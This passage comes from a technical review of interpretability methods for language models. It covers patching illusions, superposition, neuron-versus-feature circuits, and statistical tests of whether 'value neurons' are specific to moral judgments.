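Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model completed sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John hands something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model confuse the positions of the two names. Patching removed 46.7% of the logit margin between the names, but only 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. Patching the entire layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. A direction in the residual stream passed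 the same checks, removing more than 100% of the margin each time, so the method can also find directions that the model really uses.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and argued that the patches reveal facts about representations spread over many neurons. They also argued that the test fails on the toy network's third neuron, which does carry the input. By their calculation, removing the disconnected part of its direction reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8. But the output falls only because the remaining direction is shorter than one unit. If it is rescaled to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction then also gives 5, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network either way. Makelov and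 colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy case, so the real evidence comes from GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues object that the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that measuring an effect as a share of the margin can exaggerate it. If the model barely prefers one name, with a probability of 50.5%, a fall to 50.25% halves the margin but changes nothing a user would notice. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often split a signal among several components, so a component that moves half the margin matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Both points are reasonable, and reporting the margins alongside the share of changed answers would satisfy both sides. Neither point explains why patching one direction had a large effect when patching the whole layer had none.

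How often this happens in practice was unclear for some time. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls any part of a model that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention a "hidden pathway". Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters so that they could tell which interventions relied on the pathways. The models had to choose between "he" and "she", or between singular and plural verbs. The researchers trained a direction to change the pronoun. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of the direction's successes depended mainly on those pathways.

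Ordinary patching did much better in models without planted pathways, where none of the successful full patches relied heavily on later neurons outside their normal range. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, at up to five times its natural size, led to such reliance at most 0.2% of the time. This is some reassurance about both patches and moderately large additions. But Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream instead of sets of MLP neurons, and their check almost never detected planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

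For value neurons, the safest design is to copy the activations of whole neurons from real runs. In the toy network, copying the first two neurons gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the false effect disappears. Fitting a direction or a set of weights to the answer reintroduces the risk of a false effect.

Even patching whole neurons can give misleading results if the neurons normally cancel each other. Suppose two neurons have an activation of 3 on the value prompt and 0 on the opposite one, and their output weights are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Together they contribute nothing, but patching only the first lowers the first coordinate of the layer's output by 3. Han and colleagues' rule for shared neurons could select only one neuron from such a pair, because it leaves out neurons that point away from the shared axis. A researcher can check for this by also patching the whole layer. If patching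 a few neurons has a large effect and patching the whole layer has almost none, other neurons in the layer normally cancel their contribution.

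## What superposition does to claims about single neurons

A neuron can pass an ablation or patching test for a value and still fit the label "value neuron" poorly, because it may be polysemantic, meaning that it helps represent several unrelated features. A feature is any property of the text that the model represents, such as being in French or showing concern for others. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

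### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative as in gated models, and has to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction 120° from the other two:

f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Let f₁ be the value feature, say benevolence, f₂ recipes, and f₃ dates. The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction. For an ordinary recipe, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), so the readout is 1 for recipes and −0.5 for each of the other two. A ReLU in a later layer sets the negative readouts to zero, which correctly leaves only recipes.

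Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that superposition works only if few features are present at a time. In this arrangement, if all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of this kind for a similar model in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. If the features' directions are well spaced, d neurons can carry any combination of up to roughly √d features from a much larger set, and almost all random combinations of considerably more features.

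The table shows what happens to the three readouts when a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero.

| Feature present | Readouts of f₁, f₂, f₃ | Readouts with neuron 1 at zero |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ (benevolence) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| f₂ (recipes) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 |
| f₃ (dates) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, −0.75, 0.75 |

Ablating neuron 1 affects more than benevolence, even though the neuron lies exactly along the value direction and ablating it removes benevolence completely. When only f₂ is present, the same ablation lowers the readout for recipes from 1 to 0.75 and shifts the other two readouts. Mean ablation has the same effect if the three features are equally common and never occur together, because neuron 1's mean activation is then zero.

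Amplifying a neuron can also raise the readout for a feature that is absent from the input. Multiplying neuron 1 by 7, the factor that Han and colleagues used in Qwen2.5-7B, changes the activations for a recipe to (−3.5, 0.87). The readout for dates rises from −0.5 to 1, as if the recipe contained a date.

Patching can avoid this damage if the prompts match well. For example, neuron 1's activation is 0.5 on a recipe that expresses benevolence and −0.5 on the same recipe without it, while neuron 2's is 0.87 on both. Copying the −0.5 into the model's run on the benevolent recipe gives (−0.5, 0.87), the same activations as for the ordinary recipe. The patch removes only benevolence because the prompts differ in no other way.

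### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A model can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two neurons represent two features, whose directions are rotated 45° from the neurons' axes, at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition and how much from rotations or other causes.

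The cause makes little difference to an experiment on one neuron. When the first of the two rotated features is present, zeroing neuron 1 leaves a readout of 0.5 for each feature, so the model can no longer tell them apart. The cause does affect which remedy works. With the rotated features, a researcher could remove the first feature's direction instead of a neuron and leave the second feature intact. This doesn't work in the three-feature layer because the directions overlap. Removing the benevolence direction reduces the recipes feature by the same 25%.

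That figure is unusually high because the example has only two dimensions. In general, removing one feature's direction lowers another feature's readout from 1 to 1 − c², where c is the cosine between them. A cosine of −0.5 gives the 25% loss, but a cosine of 0.05, which is more realistic in a space with thousands of dimensions, gives only 0.25%.

### How shared neurons mislead

The same formula gives the effect of ablating one neuron if c is the feature's component on that neuron. If a benevolence feature is spread evenly over n neurons, each component is 1/√n, and zeroing one neuron lowers the readout by a fraction 1/n, or 0.5% for 200 neurons. If a moral verdict had a logit margin of 2 and depended on this readout alone, ablating one neuron would reduce the margin by 0.01. Liga and Yu would have missed this effect, because it is below even their very permissive "flip" threshold of 0.039.

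Single-neuron effects also seem to shrink as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only on French text and set one of them to zero in each of several models. In a 70-million-parameter model, this raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, close to the size used in most value-neuron studies, it raised the loss by 0.2%. The larger model may spread the feature over more neurons, or other parts of it may take over when the neuron is set to zero.

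The texts that activate a neuron most can also give a false idea of its role. The classic demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which examined "neuron 221", actually a coordinate of BERT's final hidden state. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the units studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

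Bolukbasi and colleagues also gave annotators the top ten sentences for random directions. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these lists, compared with 80% for the coordinates and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common.

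An MLP neuron's strongest activations can also make it look more specific than it is. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responds to the second word of "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases, but Gurnee and colleagues found that 16 of its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe". In a more recent comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned features when they used only the highest activations, but noticeably harder when the examples came from the whole range.

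The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can fail to reveal one of its roles, as well as suggest a false one. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds two numbers below 100. An automatic description of one neuron refers to the word "and" before lists, but in the addition problems the neuron's contribution to the answer distinguished sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly. The description may be accurate for ordinary text and still omit the neuron's role in arithmetic. Han and colleagues found an identifiable value-related meaning in fewer than a tenth of their selected neurons, but a neuron described as responding to something else might still contribute to a value.

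Superposition also means that the label "benevolence neuron" may describe only one of a neuron's several uses. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorted each neuron's activations into separate meanings before describing them, and the resulting descriptions predicted activations significantly better than a single description written in one pass. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a reasonable standard for matching a neuron to one concept, such as "blue". The neuron should be strongly active whenever the concept appears and close to zero otherwise, and changing it should move the output towards or away from the concept. Value-neuron studies rarely check that the neuron is close to zero when the concept is absent. ValueLocate, for example, compares a value only with its opposite, so a neuron that also responded to unrelated text, such as recipes, could easily pass.

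### Evidence for features spread over many neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to test how many neurons it takes to detect a feature. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k neurons from a layer. They trained probes with different values of k to see how accuracy depends on the number of neurons. They did this for more than 100 features, including grammar, programming languages and facts about people, in seven models of the Pythia family.

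The best evidence for superposition in "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" comes from compound words such as "social security". Some single neurons in the early layers responded to the phrase but mostly not to either word in other combinations. Each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But three of them together separated "social security" from everything else almost perfectly, because they rarely responded to the same unrelated phrases. Roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers also had large input weights and negative biases, as theory predicts for superposition.

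In the middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to a single broad context, such as French text or Go code. The expression of a value might be more like these contexts than like a two-word phrase, since it extends over whole passages. That is some reason to hope for cleaner value neurons in the middle layers, but none of the features in the study was a value.

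A probe that needs many neurons doesn't prove superposition either. Detecting athletes might take several neurons because each responds to one sport. Benevolence could likewise be a union of separate features, such as forgiving a friend and caring for a relative. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by checking which neurons are active together. A given text usually activates only one neuron in a union, but the whole group in superposition.

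Research supports the idea that at least some moral concepts are unions of narrower ones. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied five "moral foundations" from psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each foundation as a difference in means, then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for learned features that point in similar directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features closest to "care" included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress.

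To test the features, Yu and colleagues added the combined direction of the ten closest to the foundation direction to the residual stream, measured the change in answers to a moral questionnaire, and compared it with the change from adding the whole foundation direction. Across four models and five foundations, the ten features had the larger effect per unit of steering in 17 of 20 cases. Some success was likely, since the team had chosen features that pointed the same way as the foundation, and each method used its own best layer. Even so, the result is good evidence that a few learned features can replace the whole direction for steering.

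Yu and colleagues conclude that moral concepts are "distributed, layered, and partly disentangled". Their evidence that the concepts are distributed across neurons is indirect. An SAE feature is a direction in the residual stream that thousands of neurons can write to, and the study did not measure how many do, so ten features are not comparable to ten neurons. The results are better evidence of how "care" divides into parts than of how widely each part spreads across neurons.

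### Evidence for neurons as useful units

Many researchers concluded from polysemanticity that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, and turned to SAEs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* most directly challenges that conclusion. Arora and colleagues asked how many units a model needs to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They used four kinds of sentence, some with a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they selected units using 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 others.

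They call a selected set of units a circuit and evaluate it in two ways. For faithfulness, they set every unit outside the circuit to its mean and measure how much of the logit margin survives:

faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit − margin with all units at their means) / (full margin − margin with all units at their means)

To measure completeness, they set the circuit's activations to their means and compute the same ratio for the remaining margin. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since nothing outside it contributes.

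They first chose the units with integrated gradients. This method gave neurons their hundredfold advantage over MLP output coordinates, but circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. They then switched to RelP, which multiplies each neuron's difference in activation between the two sentences by a gradient from a simplified model. This model treats attention weights, the rescaling factor and the curved part of the Swish function as constants. A gated neuron then reduces to a product of two terms that both depend on the input. Multiplying the input by the gradient would count that product twice, so RelP halves the gradient there.

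With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the circuits needed were as small with neurons as with SAE features. RelP needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in the experiment. Neuron circuits also avoid the uninterpretable reconstruction error that SAEs leave because they only approximate the activations. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in tests on two Gemma models using integrated gradients.

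The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. But ablation sets each ablated unit to its average over sentences of the same kind, which preserves much of what those sentences have in common. The 200 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural, and the model may need many others to produce a verb at all.

A small circuit can also consist of polysemantic neurons. One of the most important neurons in the verb circuit is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The experiment shows only that the model needs few neurons for this task, and those neurons may also have other functions.

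Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

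The approach has clear limits. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and that automatic descriptions need to improve. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every task. All the tasks have one-word answers, whereas most advice is longer.

The faithfulness test would still be useful for studying values. Su and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues change the selected neurons and leave the rest alone. The faithfulness test is stricter. It would set all the other MLP neurons to their mean activations over value prompts and opposite prompts, then check whether the difference between the two kinds of answer remains.

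Shabalin and Piotrowski provide more support for studying single neurons. They studied transcoders, which are models trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large set of learned features. In 13 public transcoders, many of these features were near copies of single neurons. In late layers, the copies made up about half of the features active at any time. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were also near copies of neurons, which suggests that many of the other features are partly accidents of training.

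They also found that neurons did worse than learned features on 1,500 two-word phrases. The best learned feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. This fits the superposition of compound words that Gurnee and colleagues reported. Another small study, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), found that ablating a group of neurons selective for the financial sense of "bank" made a model worse at predicting sentences about finance but not sentences about rivers.

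### Why the activation function matters

Neurons are special because the activation function acts on each of them separately. For example, in a layer with two neurons and a ReLU, inputs of (1, −1) give outputs of (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45°, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The layer's output therefore depends on which directions are the neurons. The same is true of gated layers, which multiply two numbers separately for each neuron.

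Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match has no such effect, because layers only add vectors to the stream and take dot products with it. Researchers therefore call the neurons a "privileged basis", and Arora and colleagues suggest that this explains the hundredfold difference in circuit size.

Training can favor lining features up with neurons because, when a neuron carries only one feature, the activation function can cut off weak or irrelevant signals for that feature without affecting others. But this advantage can be smaller than the benefit of storing more features, as the compound words show. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to look for meaningful neurons, but each one still needs testing.

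### Choosing the unit

A direction in the residual stream is the better unit for testing whether the model uses some information about a value, regardless of which parts supply it. The direction collects the contributions of all the neurons that share the feature. However, it can't identify which neurons, or even which type of layer, produced the effect. It can also combine several things, as when Han and colleagues' prompted direction mixed a value with obedience.

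SAE features help separate such mixtures, especially when researchers don't know the parts in advance. The division of "care" into physical and emotional suffering would be hard to find with a single direction. But each model needs its own SAE, and Yu and colleagues could use SAEs only where suitable ones were available. A plausible description also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. SAEs also capture moral minimal pairs badly, as the next section describes.

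Claims about what MLP layers contribute apply more naturally to a set of neurons than to a single neuron, and are much safer. Suppose 100 neurons each add 1 unit to the readout for benevolence, along with an unrelated signal of about 1 unit with a random sign. The benevolence signals sum to 100, while the unrelated signals mostly cancel and sum to about 10. Three polysemantic neurons could identify "social security" in the same way.

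Ablating a set of neurons can also do less damage to other features than the three-feature example suggests. If benevolence depends entirely on 100 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing them removes it. An unrelated feature spread evenly over all 14,336 neurons in the layer would lose only 0.7% of its readout. But a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons, 50 of them shared with benevolence, would lose 50%. Experiments would have to show whether such a feature exists. The features most likely to share neurons with a value are those that often occur in the same texts, such as politeness, emotion or approval.

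## Testing whether the neurons are specific to values

If ablating some neurons makes a model less critical of theft, those neurons may respond to moral content. But they may instead contribute to judgments of every kind, including criticism of bad manners and careless work, or they may respond to the word "morally", which many test prompts contain. Moral prompts alone can't separate these explanations, because a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, calls for a judgment and contains the word "morally".

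Liga and colleagues separated the explanations by varying one of these properties at a time. They studied moral verdicts instead of Schwartz's values, but their design would work for values too.

### Moral pairs, other norms and descriptions

The researchers wrote minimal pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other. The reason it is better varies from pair to pair.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
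|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
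| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence also involve judging someone's conduct, but by a nonmoral standard. Liga and colleagues call these 107 pairs "normative" for short. The descriptive pairs don't involve judging anyone.

Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be. They chose the better version in each pair and rated, from 0 to 3, how much the difference depended on each standard. A pair stayed in the set only if at least four annotators agreed with both the intended better version and the intended kind of standard (moral, another norm or none). Among the 227 pairs that passed, the moral and normative pairs are clearly distinct, with average moral ratings of 2.8 and 0.2.

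Each prompt begins with two fixed sentences that describe a sunny day as good and a flat tire as bad. The phrase comes next, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". The model's score for a phrase is the total probability of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The gap between the two versions' scores measures the model's preference for the better one. The team tested seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning.

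If the neurons represent moral content, they should matter for the moral pairs with or without the cue word "morally", and much less for the etiquette pairs. If they represent judgments of conduct in general, they should matter equally for both. If they respond to the word "morally" itself, they should matter whenever it appears, even after a phrase about a harvest.

### Neurons that shift with every judgment

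Liga and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activation at the last token changes when the worse version replaces the better one. In the late layers, the neurons' average changes on moral pairs correlated with those on normative pairs at 0.70 to 0.94, depending on the model, and with those on descriptive pairs at 0.45 to 0.88. Most neurons that respond when "comforting" becomes "mocking" therefore respond in the same way when "greeting" becomes "avoiding".

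The team then chose the 25 neurons per layer that changed most consistently on half of the normative pairs, and set them to their mean activations on pairs from the other half. With the cue word, this lowered the gap for both moral and normative pairs by 3% to 20% in 10 of the 14 models. In eight of those 10, it also lowered the gap for descriptive pairs. In Llama-3.2-1B, the moral gap fell by 15%, although the team had used no moral pairs to choose the neurons. A researcher who compared only moral with immoral prompts would probably have found many of the same neurons and called them moral.

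The results were less uniform without the cue word. In five models, the ablation lowered the moral and normative gaps but not the descriptive one. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, it raised the moral gap by as much as 31%. In these models, some of the chosen neurons may dampen a judgment that other components produce.

### Neurons that favour moral pairs

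Liga and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond differently to moral and normative pairs, but the number they found was uninformative. With the cue word, moral pairs change the models' activations by 13% to 91% more than normative pairs do, so every neuron involved in judgment looks specific to moral pairs. The team tried to correct for this by dividing each neuron's response by the total response of its layer, but tens of thousands of neurons per model still passed the test.

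Topic explains at least some of these differences. When the team compared groups of 32 pairs, up to 1,900 neurons distinguished moral pairs about care from other moral pairs, even though both groups involve the same standard. Comparing moral with normative pairs usually gave much higher counts, ranging from 180 to 47,000 neurons. However, comparisons between kinds of norm, which differ in both standard and topic, didn't consistently give higher counts than the comparison within morality. We therefore can't tell from the counts whether a neuron responds to the moral standard or to the usual topics of moral pairs.

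Ablation gave a clearer result. The team used half of the pairs to choose the 25 neurons per layer with the largest moral-versus-normative difference. They then ablated these neurons on the other half by setting each to its mean, and repeated the test with the halves swapped. These neurons make up 0.1% to 0.2% of a model's MLP neurons. The table shows the change in each gap without the cue word, minus the average change from ablating ten random sets of neurons with similar activity.

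| Model | Moral, base | Normative, base | Moral, instruction-tuned | Normative, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −9% | −1% | −4% | −4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −8% | −2% | +7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5% | 0% | −9% | +1% |
| Gemma-2B | +13% | +1% | −5% | +3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −7% | −8% | −2% | +1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1% | +1% | +12% | +3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +2% | −2% | +7% | +1% |

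Liga and colleagues count a fall in the gap as specific to moral pairs if it is statistically clear and clearly larger than the fall for normative pairs. The three base Llama models and the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama meet this standard. With the cue word, the moral gap changed by between −4% and +1%, and only the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama had a specific fall (3%).

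These falls are probably not all due to chance. Five of the 28 combinations of model and prompt met the standard. If the standard uses 95% intervals, neurons with no real effect would meet it less than 2.5% of the time, so fewer than one combination would be expected to meet it by chance. But the same procedure raised the moral gap by 7% to 13% in four other models, including the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B. The neurons that favour moral pairs therefore don't have the same effect in every model, or even in two versions of one model.

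To find out what these neurons respond to, the team wrote pairs of "twins" that share a situation and differ only in who bears the consequences. "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" is a moral matter, while doing so without fastening "your own seatbelt" is a prudential one. In Llama-3.2-1B without the cue word, ablating the neurons lowered the gap by 5.9% for the moral twins and 5.4% for the prudential ones. The drop was clearly larger for the moral twins only in the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, by one to two percentage points. So the neurons respond mostly to the situation, such as a dangerous car journey, and hardly at all to the moral standard.

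The neurons don't respond only to loaded words such as "mocking", though. In another test, the two versions of a pair differed only in a neutral word, such as "with" or "without". Ablation still lowered the moral gap by 6% in Llama-3.2-1B and by 3% in the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, without lowering the normative gap. Both tests provide weaker evidence than the main experiment, because only 23 sets of twins were usable and three language models, not people, checked the pairs. The models' judgments had agreed well with the annotators' on the main pairs, but were more lenient.

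The models' answers differ between the twins. In 11 of the 28 combinations, the model preferred the better version more strongly when other people would bear the consequences, and this preference was not weaker in any combination. Something in these models gives more weight to harm to others, but the selected neurons explain very little of this effect.

### Attention heads and SAE features

The results for attention heads are clearer, partly because Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and analyses for the heads before running any model on the new pairs, while the neuron analyses were exploratory. For each model, they took ten heads that an earlier search had linked to moral answers and measured their share of all heads' patching effects. The share was the same for moral and normative pairs with the cue word (a ratio of 1.00), and slightly smaller for moral pairs without it (0.90).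 With the cue word, mean ablation of the ten heads removed a median of 23% of the moral gap and 28% of the normative gap.

A classifier given the output of these heads identified which of the five standards a pair involved with a median accuracy of 83%. It did equally well with ten random heads. A probe can therefore identify a category from components with no special role in judging it, which is a reason for caution about value neurons chosen with probes.

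The SAE features that the earlier search had linked to morality mostly detect the word "morally". When a descriptive phrase such as the one about the harvest ended in that word, the features were 70% to 99% as active as on moral phrases. On moral phrases without the word, their activity fell to 1% to 33% of its usual level.

SAEs also capture little of what changes within a pair. Let d be the difference between the model's hidden states on the two versions, and d̂ the difference between the SAE's two reconstructions. The share captured is:

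R² = 1 − |d − d̂|² / |d|²

An R² of 1 means the SAE reconstructed the difference perfectly, and 0 is the score it would get if it missed the difference entirely. With the cue word, R² was below zero in 13 of the 14 SAEs, so the reconstructed difference was less accurate than assuming no difference at all. Without the cue word, R² was between 0.10 and 0.49. An SAE can reconstruct the hidden state for each prompt fairly well and still miss the difference between two similar prompts, because that difference is a small part of the hidden state. Failing to find moral features in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

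### Whether the same neurons matter from prompt to prompt

A value neuron should also contribute to the value on more than a few prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on tasks with definite answers, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, completing a sentence with the right name, finding an object's colour in a passage, and answering two sets of school science questions. For each task, the procedure was:

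1. Score every MLP neuron on each of 1,000 examples with a gradient-based attribution method, and keep the top 10% for that example.
2. Collect the neurons that appear in at least half of these lists. They form the task's circuit.
3. Set the circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 other examples.

The circuits covered a median of about 4% of each example's list, compared with 78% to 89% when the units were whole attention heads and MLP layers. This is more than chance, since practically no neuron would appear in half of the lists if they were random. But most neurons that score highly on one addition problem don't score highly on most others.

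Ablating the few recurring neurons still reduced accuracy more than ablating random neurons did. Averaged over tasks and models, the difference was about half of the original accuracy. On the task of choosing a name, however, ablating the circuit left accuracy unchanged. From a parallel experiment with SAE features, Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while those that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

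They measured specificity by comparing the damage from different circuits:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit

The gap was 29.4 or 26.8 percentage points for neurons, depending on the attribution method, and only 0.7 or 5.4 points for heads and layers. With mean ablation, the gaps for neurons were slightly larger. This is encouraging for research on value neurons because it shows that sets of neurons can be much more specific than larger parts of a model.

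However, addition and science questions have little in common, so specificity is easier to achieve. The only two tasks whose neuron circuits overlapped substantially were the two sets of science questions, and benevolence and universalism are probably closer to that case. The choice of attribution method also affected which neurons were found. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either.

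The main value-neuron studies choose one fixed list of neurons per value, either by averaging over many prompts or by comparing output weights with an average direction. Such a list can miss neurons that contribute to a value only in some contexts, such as neurons that contribute to benevolence only in advice about work. Su and colleagues could check this with their existing dataset by selecting neurons separately from questions about family and questions about the arts, then measuring how much the two lists overlap.

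### Separate prompts for selection and testing

Ranking many neurons favours those that score highly by luck. Even if no neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responded differently to two sets of prompts, and every measured difference was random noise, the top 50 of its 458,752 MLP neurons would average about 3.9 standard errors above zero. Those 50 neurons would average about zero on new prompts.

Real effects can also shrink on new prompts. When Liga and colleagues removed a set of SAE features from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the moral gap fell by 0.10 on the pairs they had used to choose the features. When they chose the features on one half of the pairs and tested them on the other half, the gap fell by 0.05.

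The prompts used to test the neurons need to differ in content as well as wording from those used to find them. If both sets include rephrasings of the same dilemma, neurons that respond to incidental details of that dilemma can pass the test. In ValueInsight, the two sets would need different descriptions of people as well as different questions. The threshold for selecting neurons and the strength of the edit also need to be chosen on separate data, because choosing the settings that work best on the test questions exaggerates the result.

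Even with separate data, components chosen on moral pairs may do slightly better on other moral pairs, because the selection favours whatever those pairs have in common. Liga and colleagues checked for this by also choosing heads on normative pairs. With the cue word, heads chosen on moral pairs had a 4% larger share of the effect on new moral pairs than on normative ones, and heads chosen on normative pairs had a 1% larger share on normative pairs than on moral ones. This leaves almost no advantage that is specific to morality. Researchers could test value neurons in the same way, by selecting neurons for benevolence and for politeness with the same rule and comparing how much more each set affects its own content than the other's.

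### Random neurons that make a fair comparison

Editing random neurons is a fair control only if it disturbs the model about as much as editing the selected ones. Multiplying a neuron's activation aᵢ by f changes the layer's output by (f − 1)aᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is the neuron's output weight vector, so the disturbance depends on the size of the activation and the length of wᵢ. Editing random neurons whose activations are usually near zero would barely change the output, whatever those neurons represent. For mean ablation, the random neurons' activations should vary about as much as those of the selected neurons, because that variation determines how far the edit moves them.

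A neuron's layer also matters, because a late neuron affects the answer almost directly, while later layers can amplify or offset the effect of an early one. If the selected neurons are mostly in the middle of the model and the random ones are spread over all layers, the comparison partly measures the effect of depth.

For methods that select neurons by direction, the random edit also needs to push as far along the value direction as the edit to the selected neurons does. If the random edit then raises the value score just as much, the selected neurons are merely an efficient way to push in that direction.

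The number of random sets also limits the conclusion. If the selected neurons have a larger effect than all n random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). This is about 9% with ten sets, and reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 19 sets. Liga and colleagues used ten random sets for the neurons, but only to estimate the average effect of a disturbance. They judged the remaining effect by its variation across pairs, which doesn't show how unusual the selected set is compared with other sets of similar neurons.

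### Correcting for hundreds of thousands of tests

Testing every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B at the 5% level would produce about 23,000 false positives if none had a real effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so a neuron's difference would have to exceed 5.3 standard errors. For a neuron active on half of the prompts, that is about 6 percentage points, twice ValueLocate's threshold, even with 3,750 independent prompts on each side. The study of safety neurons in vision-language models used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict because it allows a small share of false discoveries.

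A common way to compute p-values is to shuffle the prompt labels many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. For a single neuron to pass a test corrected for testing all 458,752 neurons, this would take about nine million shuffles. Selecting a group of neurons on one set of prompts and testing the whole group once on another is much easier. Ten values then require only ten tests, although a positive result does not establish anything with certainty about any individual neuron in the group.

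Cosine rules such as NeVA's need a different version of this test, because output weights don't vary from prompt to prompt. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random vectors and a fixed direction have a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016. If output weights were random, NeVA's top 3% would start at an absolute cosine of about 0.034, and only absolute cosines above about 0.083 would pass a Bonferroni correction for the whole model. Real output weights aren't random, so directions from probes trained on shuffled labels would be a better baseline.

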